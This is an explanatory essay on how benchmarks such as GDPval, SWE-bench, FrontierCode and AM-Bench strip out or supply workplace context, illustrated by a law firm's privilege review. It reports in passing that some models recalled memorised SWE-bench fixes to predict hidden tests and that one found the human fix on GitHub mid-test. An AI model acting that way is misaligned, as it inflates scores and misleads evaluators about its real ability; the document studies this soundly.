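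OpenAI's GDPval is a good benchmark to follow through this process because its builders documented most of what they did. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task has a request, often some files, and a professional's finished work to compare with the model's.

### How a stage plot becomes a test item

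In one of these tasks, a technician for a touring band has to draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows each venue where the microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers go. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces the full request.

Benchmark builders choose self-contained tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. A reviewer from the same occupation also had to confirm that a colleague could do the task with the information provided. The stage plot qualifies, but the Dana email would not, because no lawyer could classify it without finding out who Dana is.

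A score on self-contained tasks, such as making stage plots, can be accurate for those tasks but too high for a technician's whole job, which also includes phoning a venue that has the wrong equipment. If a model does acceptable work on 85% of the self-contained tasks and 40% of the rest, and each kind makes up half of the job, then it does acceptable work on 62.5% of the whole job.

Next, the builders remove confidential material. GDPval uses fictitious names for private individuals, and the musicians in the stage plot task are called Vox1, Vox2, Guitar, Bass and Drums. This takes little away from a diagram, but it can remove the deciding fact from an email. If a builder replaced "Dana" with "Employee 14", a model with the staff directory still couldn't tell whether a lawyer was involved, so its score would understate what it could do inside the company.

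The builders then attach the files the task needs. About two-thirds of GDPval tasks require at least one, and the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published average about two each. Someone who had already done the work picked those files, whereas a new employee might have to find them among thousands in a shared folder. Picking the files for the model inflates its score, just as medical histories written after the diagnosis inflated the scores of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

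Making the request precise gives the model even more information. The technician's request includes details about the band: the drummer needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position, the singers like to hear themselves through floor monitors as well as earpieces, and the bass player wants a microphone for occasional banter. On tour, a technician would learn most of this by asking the band or working a few shows. Because the model is given these details, the score doesn't measure whether it would have asked for them.

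Patwardhan and colleagues have some evidence that requests this detailed are realistic. Their graders rated 89% of the requests in the published set as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as professionals would expect in real life, and 8% as underspecified. But the graders judged finished requests, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what the task is often takes effort in real jobs.

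Finally, the builders choose a grading method. In GDPval, professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's without knowing which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. These graders know the trade but have never met the band. They might reject a layout this drummer would have liked or accept one the drummer would hate, so the score could be too low or too high.

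Graders also disagree. Pairs of them agreed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices if there were no ties. This noise pulls scores toward 50%. If all the disagreement comes from independent mistakes, each grader prefers the worse piece of work about 18% of the time. A model that is truly better on 20% of tasks would then seem to win 31% of them, and one that is truly better on 90% would seem to win 76%.

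### What a shorter request takes away

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detailed requests help by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length and giving them to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Human graders judged its work to be worse than when it had the full prompts, and the researchers report that models struggled to figure out the context.

The cuts removed several kinds of help. Some of the deleted text covered where to find data in the attached files, which the model could still have found by reading them. Some explained how to approach the problem, which an experienced professional would know. If GPT-5 failed without either of these, it lacked skill. But the cuts also removed details about the format of the finished work. A client's preferred format may not appear in any file, in which case a professional would have had to ask about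 it too.

The experiment would be more informative if human experts had also worked from the short prompts. If they had lost as much as GPT-5 did, we would know that nobody can infer the missing details. The experiment also tested only one model, from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer model that fills ordinary gaps from context and asks specific questions when the answer could change the result, so current models may lose less.

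Writing a full request takes time, which matters when a firm works out how much a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of the published tasks and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work beat the human's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't better, the average time is:

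> 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

The 44-minute saving doesn't include the time spent writing the request. A technician who draws the stage plot alone has no reason to write down what the drummer likes. If explaining that to GPT-5 took more than 44 minutes, using the model would have wasted time.

Scores have risen since then. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI reports 84.9% for its later GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If ties count as acceptable and the other times stay the same, the calculation now gives about 175 minutes, so the expert could spend nearly four hours writing the request before using up the time saved. For many jobs, an hour spent on a detailed request would now be worthwhile.

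Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, in which models can browse the web and run programs. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so these three are effectively tied. The ratings come from comparing models with each other, so they don't show how far ahead of a professional any of them is. They are also based on OpenAI's original tasks, though OpenAI has said it plans more interactive versions with tasks that require a model to build up context.

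### Bug reports without the conversation

Software benchmarks follow similar steps, but a program usually does the grading. The best known is SWE-bench, from 2023. Each problem gives the model a real bug report and the code of one of 12 open-source projects, as it was before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and a program runs hidden tests on it. Some tests come from the original fix and check that the bug is gone. The others check that what worked before still works.

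A test written for one particular fix can reject a good alternative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another case, a programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes, but the model receives the report on only one of the bugs.

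Such faults make the score too low, and they are common among the problems that models fail. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI later audited 138 of them that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests required details that the description didn't give, in 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't specify, and 5.1% had other faults.

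That is about 82 faulty problems. If nobody could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score on the whole set using only the document would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so better programming could have added only about three points, rather than the 19 points that separated it from 100%.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A plausible reason, given in the audit, is that people write bug reports and fixes for each other, often during long discussions between maintainers and contributors. A contributor who is unsure what to call a function can ask, but a model being tested gets only part of the exchange and has to meet requirements that people settled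 in another part.

Some SWE-Bench Pro tests check too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's automated review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the human engineers put the share at 9.4%. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because other faults lower scores, nobody can correct these pass rates by simply adding or subtracting 30 points.

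### Code that passes but a maintainer would reject

Even a fair test checks only part of what a maintainer cares about. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measured how much difference this makes. It hired four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) and asked them to review 296 AI-written code changes as they would in their normal work, either accepting each one or requesting revisions. The code changes came from five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025).

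METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, without telling them where each change came from. They accepted only 68% of these human changes. They judged about 85% of them to be at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the rejected ones were probably close. This suggests that reviewer noise plays a large part in the final decision. Some rejections may also reflect standards that have changed since the projects accepted the code.

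METR therefore divides the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68. Suppose a model's fixes pass the automated tests on 60 of 100 problems and the maintainers accept 24 of them. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate from 24% to about 35% and narrows the gap from 36 points to about 25.

In the real data, the raw gap averaged 34.9 points and the adjusted gap 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would accept about 23% of attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise.

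METR counted a change that failed the tests as a rejection without asking a maintainer. This seems reasonable, since a check of 27 problems found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The adjustment is less certain, because maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes from their own projects and accepted them too readily, in which case the true gap would be smaller. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may reflect a strict reviewer as much as a demanding project.

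### Project conventions and plain bugs

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Sometimes the change didn't solve the problem, or it solved it but broke other code. These are bugs that the tests missed, and the remedy is better programming or better tests. In other cases, the code worked but its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards.

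Only part of that last group depends on knowing the project. Any good programmer can tell that code is needlessly long, but a newcomer may not know that a project always reports errors in a certain way. METR's category combines the two, so it doesn't show how many rejections were due to project conventions. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more changes whose only problem was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

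METR (2025) separated these faults in more detail in an earlier, smaller study, using 18 real tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, two had other quality problems, and only one had a bug in its core functionality.

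These faults were mostly about project standards, which the model could have found in the project's files or followed by copying the style of the surrounding code. METR chose projects that discuss everything in public and document their code well, read all 18 task descriptions, and concluded that none required private knowledge. The failures are therefore mostly evidence that the model lacked skill or that its instructions didn't tell it to check the standards. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original maintainers took to do the tasks from scratch.

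The 24-point gap measures what the automated grader leaves out, and very little of that seems to be facts hidden from the model. A company might therefore gain less from giving the model more project history than from telling it to read the style guide and run the formatting tools.

METR is cautious about its results for the same reason. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, and it expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. The maintainers also reviewed old problems without the automatic checks they normally use.

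### The same job in 5 minutes or 81

Maintainers do have an advantage that files don't easily supply. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also from METR, compared the people who maintain one of METR's own internal projects with outside contractors on real problems from that project. Both could read the code. The maintainers had worked with it before and the contractors had not. Four tasks have times for both:

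| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Score for the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashes | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Change how a statistical method weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One part of a problem that combined two requests | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Write simple comments in 10 files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means a maintainer would accept the work as it is, 0.75 means it is acceptable despite small flaws, and 0.25 means it needs minor changes first. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long and did slightly worse on two of the tasks.

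Four tasks are too few for a reliable average, and familiarity with the project wasn't the only difference. Some contractors had to look up DVC, a tool the project uses, or remind themselves what bootstrapping, a standard statistical method, is. A maintainer of a different project who knew both would have been faster without knowing this one. So the 5-to-18 range reflects both knowledge of the project and more general professional knowledge.

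The AI models had the opposite weakness. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 showed consistent knowledge of the tools and techniques but had trouble with the larger context of a real project. They never succeeded at the comment-writing task, which took a maintainer only five minutes. These models are from 2024, and current ones are far better at navigating a large project.

The result still matters for how people read METR's "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress. It is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR mostly times people who are new to the task. A model that fixes the plotting step has done a job that took the contractor 81 minutes, but it has saved the maintainer only five minutes. A time horizon can therefore be accurate when the model is compared with a capable outsider, but far too long when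 it is compared with the person who would normally do the work.

Knowing the project also made people more consistent judges. When two maintainers scored the same code changes, their scores had a correlation of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per change, and contractors took 8. Some of the disagreement between a benchmark's graders may therefore come from hiring people who don't know the project and make different guesses about its standards. But METR's maintainers turned down 32% of human changes in the later study, which shows that knowing a project doesn't remove all disagreement.

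### Tests that maintainers write themselves

Newer benchmarks try to include the maintainer's standards. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects on a benchmark called FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task and wrote down what a change must do before they would accept it. Much like a human contributor, the model gets a short description of the task and the project's written guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but not the maintainer's list.

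In one task, the model has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where warnings go, the lines of a single warning would end up in different places. The maintainer would not accept this. No test of the program's output would catch the fault, but a programmer who thought about future changes could avoid it without private knowledge of the project.

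At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On version 1.1, OpenAI reports 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest 100 and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5. A change scores zero if it misses any essential requirement and can lose points for smaller flaws, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score and could be much higher.

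These results suggest that 2026 models meet maintainers' standards on at least half of a deliberately difficult set of tasks. They don't directly update METR's 24-point gap, because the tasks and grading differ. FrontierCode also depends on maintainers being able to write down why they reject code. A maintainer who dislikes a change but can't explain why can't easily add that objection to the grading, so a score may still be too high for work that depends on such reactions.

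*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared AI-written and human-written changes meant to make software run faster. The changes came from projects on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, rather than from a test. Project owners accepted 57% of the changes written by AI agents and 65% of those written by people. This eight-point difference is much smaller than METR's gap, but people had chosen which tasks to give the agents and may have corrected the agents' work before submitting it.

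The accepted AI changes also had a median waiting time of about two minutes (0.03 hours), compared with 2.65 hours for the human ones. That is too little time to review much code. Some people may have accepted the AI changes without checking them, but many had probably asked for them and already knew what they wanted. METR's maintainers lacked that context when they received a stranger's fix to an old problem.

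### When the model already knows the case

In the cases so far, the model has known less than the people it is compared with. It can know more than they do when a benchmark uses public material, because it may have learned about the case in training. Its score will then overstate how well it would do on private work.

OpenAI has shown that models can reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory. It had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the lines of code that a programmer had added years earlier when given a short hint. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix when given only the task's identification number.

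A model that can recall a fix when pressed may not use it when solving the problem, but OpenAI also found a case where one did. Some hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the real project had added this setting around version 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behavior. A programmer who had worked on the project might also have known this.

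GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. If the model solved all of them from memory, that added about six points to its score. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so the total effect of memorization on scores is unknown. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

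A model can also look up the answer during the test. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times found the human's fix on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts. Benchmark builders can prevent this by cutting off internet access, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

Legal researchers should worry about this too, because they often test software on the Enron emails, a large collection that American regulators made public after the energy company collapsed in 2001. Many websites, books and court records discuss the company and its staff. A model may therefore have learned in training which people in the emails were lawyers, what the traders were accused of and what happened afterwards. Cormack and Grossman had a similar concern about the opioid archive.

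What a model remembers from training may change its scores on the Enron emails, but we won't know until somebody measures the effect. The evidence from software shows that models can remember public material in detail, but not that they remember minor employees in half a million emails. In SWE-bench, the models had memorized answers, whereas a model tested on Enron might know that a certain name belongs to a company lawyer without having learned any reviewer's decisions. It would then have the equivalent of a staff directory, even though the researchers believed they had given it only the email.

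## Giving a model the missing context

A model won't have learned in training who Dana is if the matter is private, so the law firm has to supply that knowledge. The firm can write the model a brief or train it on past decisions. It can also let the model search the case file, keep notes, or ask someone who knows the case. These methods suit different kinds of outside knowledge and fail in different ways.

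### A written brief

A brief is a page or two added to the model's instructions before it reads any documents. It explains the dispute, the purpose of the review and any special terms, and it lists the people involved with their roles. If the list includes "Dana, in-house counsel, export compliance" and another line mentions the customs inquiry, the model would probably mark the Dana email as privileged. A brief can also include other recorded facts and any convention that somebody has noticed. It won't mention this morning's phone call unless the writer knows about it.

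A writer who includes everything for fear of forgetting a fact can also cause errors, because extra background can mislead people, as it did the fingerprint examiners, and length alone can make a model perform worse. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler text between the facts and the question in short problems, and in a separate run asked the models to copy out each problem. With inputs of 30,000 tokens (word fragments), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24%. Scores also fell when the filler was blank space. GPT-4o's scores fell much less, by at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks with blank filler.

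Those models are from 2024, but newer ones still have trouble. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as the input grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they made least use of evidence in the middle. In *LEAPS* (2026), as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models stayed fairly good at recalling a fact but got steadily worse at tracking things that change.

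A model might find Dana's entry in a fifty-page brief and still overlook a later page recording Dana's move from the legal department to sales. A short brief that lists each person's roles with dates reduces this risk. Having the model copy out the entries it needs before deciding may also help. A similar step raised GPT-4o's scores on one long-input test by up to 4%.

### Whether a model can use unfamiliar material

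A brief is useful only if the model can apply what it has just read. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from Tencent and Fudan University, measures this ability. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models could hardly have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. A model solved less than 1% of the tasks without the material. Ten leading models from 2025 that were given the material solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

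The scoring is very strict because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. Many failures were therefore near misses that a lawyer checking the work might easily fix.

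Zhong and colleagues also found that at least 55% of the criteria tested a local rule, such as the exact warning to write in a log when an event number is missing. About three-quarters of these rules couldn't be guessed from the question, but nearly all were somewhere in the material. GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of the tasks when it listed the local rules first, then wrote an answer, checked it against the list and corrected it. A review team could use the same method and also have a lawyer correct the list of rules before the model opened any emails.

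Newer models may well do better on CL-bench, but messy material was still difficult for models in early 2026. *CL-bench Life* (2026) is a companion test based on material such as group chats and personal notes. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks. Models often mixed up the people in the group chats. An email thread in which colleagues call the same lawyer "Dana", "D" and "legal" could cause the same confusion, so a list of people should include their nicknames.

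### Search over the case file

Whoever writes the brief can't predict which facts each email will need. A model with search can look for those facts as it reads each one. It might search for Dana's name and find a signature that reads "Associate General Counsel", then search for shipments held that week and find the customs notice. Search can reach any fact in the file, including thousands that wouldn't fit in a brief.

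There is good evidence that this helps people who have many documents to review. American courts issue default judgments when a defendant fails to respond to a lawsuit, and someone has to check that the plaintiff has met the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested an assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the relevant filings. In a study with 66 law students, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that took extensive searching. These figures are the largest gains, not averages, and the students were checking the assistant's quotations, as a cautious law firm would.

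Models can also search reasonably well on their own. Letta's *Context-Bench* tests whether they can find and reason about information in a set of files, and the best score in February 2026 was 83%.

A search can still miss the rule that governs a decision, because it tends to return text that resembles the question. Suppose a memo tells reviewers to send all second-hand legal advice to a senior colleague. The memo doesn't mention Dana or shipments, so a search for either won't find it. This may be why none of the twelve existing methods that Zhong and colleagues tried, several of which used search, improved GPT-5.1's score by even one point. Rules that apply to every email should go in the brief, so the model doesn't have to look for them.

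Models also have trouble noticing what a file lacks. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall. On poems, it scored about 73% at finding removed lines and nearly 99.5% at finding inserted ones. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised three models' scores by 35.7% on average.

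These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a case file is harder in that the model has no complete copy to compare it with. If a search finds no sign that anyone forwarded the Dana email, perhaps nobody did, or perhaps the firm never collected the mailbox that would show it. The firm can mark such gaps itself, with entries like "Dana: role unknown" or "March mailbox: not collected".

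Each search also adds a step where the model can go wrong. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), doubling the number of steps in a task multiplied a model's odds of success by about 0.64. Adding filler lowered success overall but didn't make this decline noticeably steeper. Shortening the running history did make it steeper, and the odds halved with each doubling. A firm should therefore keep its brief short, but it shouldn't automatically delete earlier material from an unfinished task.

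### Notes carried from one email to the next

A contract attorney who works out on Monday that Dana is a lawyer still knows it on Friday, but a model usually starts each new task without information from earlier ones unless its software saves notes. With notes, it could record Dana's title at email 40 and use it at email 900. The notes can include facts and conventions that the model finds during the review that weren't in the brief.

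Saving notes isn't always better than keeping the whole history in the model's input. In Snorkel AI's results for a test of learning across related tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.189 with the full history, 0.148 with a separate memory system and 0.104 with a notepad. The memory system did better on the test's separate measure of gain, at 0.224 against 0.189. But a large review would soon exceed the model's input limit, so it would need notes of some kind.

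*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as personal assistants over 60 simulated days of insurance, housing and work problems. GPT-6 Astra resolved 61.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 36.1%, although Astra ran in different software, which makes the comparison less reliable. For the other five systems, Zhang and colleagues could check the model's last input before the deadline, and in 35.5% of failures it still contained the key facts. A model could likewise have a note of Dana's job in its input and fail to act on it.

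A mistaken note can do more harm than a missing one. In one run, a Qwen model had a request rejected, guessed that another record was missing, and saved an instruction to wait for it. Five days later it was still waiting, though nothing in the rejection called for that record. Zhang and colleagues then gave another Qwen model a note containing a false rule against contacting someone. The model made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials, and in 8 after they reworded the note. When they corrected the note, it inquired in all 60.

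If the review model infers at email 40 that Dana runs the warehouse, because Dana keeps writing about shipments, it could misjudge every later email that mentions Dana, and its errors would look consistent. The software should save the evidence with each note, so that a lawyer can see that "Dana runs the warehouse" was a guess.

### Training on past decisions

A developer can also train the model on thousands of emails that lawyers have labeled, until its labels resemble theirs. This can teach the model conventions and some tacit knowledge, but not one-off facts such as this morning's phone call.

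Lawyers have tried this for years. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) describes an attempt to build a classifier for each of several popular search terms, such as "Legal", "Attorney", "Privilege" and "Counsel", and use those classifiers in new matters. The Dana email contains none of these words, so it would probably never have reached a classifier.

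The best-known evidence that a model can pass on unstated practice comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 support agents, some of whom received an assistant that suggested replies. Its training data included past conversations labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, and their wording became more like that of the best agents. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

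This suggests the assistant had learned some of what good agents do, including things they might not have thought to teach. Two differences make the result less encouraging for privilege review. The support agents could ignore a bad suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the model would have done alone. The training data also recorded whether the customer's problem was solved, but a law firm usually has only its reviewers' opinions.

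A model trained on reviewers' labels, without outcomes, avoids some of the reviewers' errors and copies others. Suppose a firm has 1,000 past emails that relay legal advice secondhand. All are privileged, but reviewers wrongly marked 200 of them "not privileged". If those mistakes were random, "privileged" is still the most common label for any such email, and a well-trained model could get nearly all 1,000 right. It would do better than the reviewers, just as the algorithm that imitated bail judges did better than the judges.

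If the 200 are instead the emails that give only the lawyer's first name, the model will learn to clear those, and it will get the Dana email wrong. A test based on the same reviewers' labels would then rank the two models in the wrong order, giving 100% to the model that copied the mistake and 80% to the one that had learned to ignore random slips. Independent labels from a second lawyer would show which kind of error the firm has.

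### What a perfect reader would still lack

Even a model that read every file perfectly would get some emails wrong, because some facts were never recorded. In the invented set of 1,000 emails, 300 were ambiguous. Suppose the files settle 240 of those, the other 60 depend on phone calls nobody recorded, and 24 of those 60 are privileged. The highest possible accuracy rises from 88% to 97.6%, but following the most accurate rule would still send 24 privileged emails to the other side.

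Other facts are in files that the model isn't allowed to open. Suppose the law firm also represents the customs broker, whose file explains the inquiry. The firm owes the broker confidentiality, so its lawyers generally can't use that file to help the manufacturer, and a model shouldn't either. A search system can check permissions before opening each document. Training is harder to control, because once a model has been trained on several clients' decisions, it is hard to separate what it learned from each of them. This limits how far a firm can pool its past reviews, even if pooling would make the model more accurate.

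Records of past decisions may also leave out the reasons for them. Suppose reviewers marked Dana's emails privileged in March but not in April, because Dana had moved to sales. If nobody recorded the move, a model trained on the labels might learn that Dana's emails are privileged about half the time, or it might learn a pattern in the wording that is unrelated to the move. The attorneys in Keeling and colleagues' test wrote down why they gave each document its label. A firm that did this routinely would have much better material to give a later model.

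### Whether models ask

A question to the manager could bring this morning's call to light, but the model has to realize that it needs to ask.

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when researchers shortened its instructions, but that experiment removed several kinds of help at once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed one kind at a time from 48 computer tasks. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four different harnesses (the software that runs a model and gives it tools). These are the averages for complete instructions and for three of the six incomplete versions:

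| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal or the context was missing, the models usually left the work unfinished, which a supervisor would notice. When a rule was missing, they finished as often as ever but broke the rule. Nobody had told them the rule, so the 0% isn't evidence of poor skill, but it shows how easily this kind of gap goes unnoticed. A model that doesn't know to send second-hand legal advice to a senior colleague will label the Dana email and move on.

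The models seldom asked for information or permission. Across the incomplete versions, they did so in about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 27% in the fourth. Nobody answered these requests, but Huang and colleagues estimated that if every request had received complete information, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing and only from 0% to 3.2% when a rule was missing.

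### Whether they ask the right thing

A reviewer could ask many questions about the Dana email, but most of the answers would change nothing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the questions that matter. A model has to plan something, such as a morning's rides for two vehicles, using records that are incomplete or out of date. It can question a person, or a second model playing one, who knows the missing facts.

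Because these are mathematical planning problems, Tang and colleagues could calculate how much each fact is worth. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best one possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short, up to 1. Then:

> regret from not knowing a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Each plan's score is the worse of its two losses, and the regret is the lowest score among the plans. A regret of zero means that one plan is best either way. In a candy-making task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the regret is zero. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, and the regret from not knowing it is 0.093.

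The value of a question also depends on what the model already knows. In the ride task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has zero regret by itself, but 0.141 once the model knows the other facts. Similarly, whether somebody forwarded the Dana email outside the company makes no difference to privilege if Dana runs the warehouse, but it may decide whether the email is privileged if Dana was giving legal advice.

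Tang and colleagues compared each model's first plan when it had to ask with its plan when it received every fact at the start:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Average loss when it had to ask | Average loss with every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
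| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from failing to learn them. Asking more questions wasn't enough. For many of the facts that mattered, Tang and colleagues had added a similar fact that didn't matter, such as the return time of the other vehicle. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar ones that didn't. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

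The test was harder than office work in one way, because the person with the facts could answer only questions about specific things. Asking "any other constraints?" got no useful reply, though a helpful colleague would probably have mentioned a few. In other ways, the test may have made that person more helpful than real people are. When 19 participants played the role, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without supplying the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. These participants had the facts written in front of them, while a busy manager would have to remember them.

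Developers can train models to ask better questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models that were only told to ask either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the reply raised the probability of the correct answer. Under that scheme, "Is Dana a lawyer?" should earn a larger reward than "Can you tell me more?" Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of unclear instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

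Even a well-chosen question may not get a reliable answer. If the model asks the manager this week whether Dana was giving legal advice, the manager will probably remember the call, but six months later the manager may remember only that it took place. By then the manager may also know that a "yes" would keep the other side from seeing the email, so a lawyer should check the answer with Dana before relying on it.

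## Designing a fair comparison of experts and models

After a law firm gives a model a brief, a search tool and someone to question, the firm still has to find out whether the model reviews email as well as a lawyer. A single accuracy score can't show this, because it combines the effects of missing information, missing skill and noise. The firm can separate these effects only if it plans the test before anyone labels an email. Suppose it wants to test a model's privilege decisions on 1,000 emails from the manufacturer's lawsuit.

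### Deciding what to measure

"Can the model judge privilege?" might mean "Does it know the law?" or "Would it make the right decisions in this case with the firm's software?" The same score can be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on the other. This is a problem of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define as how far a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

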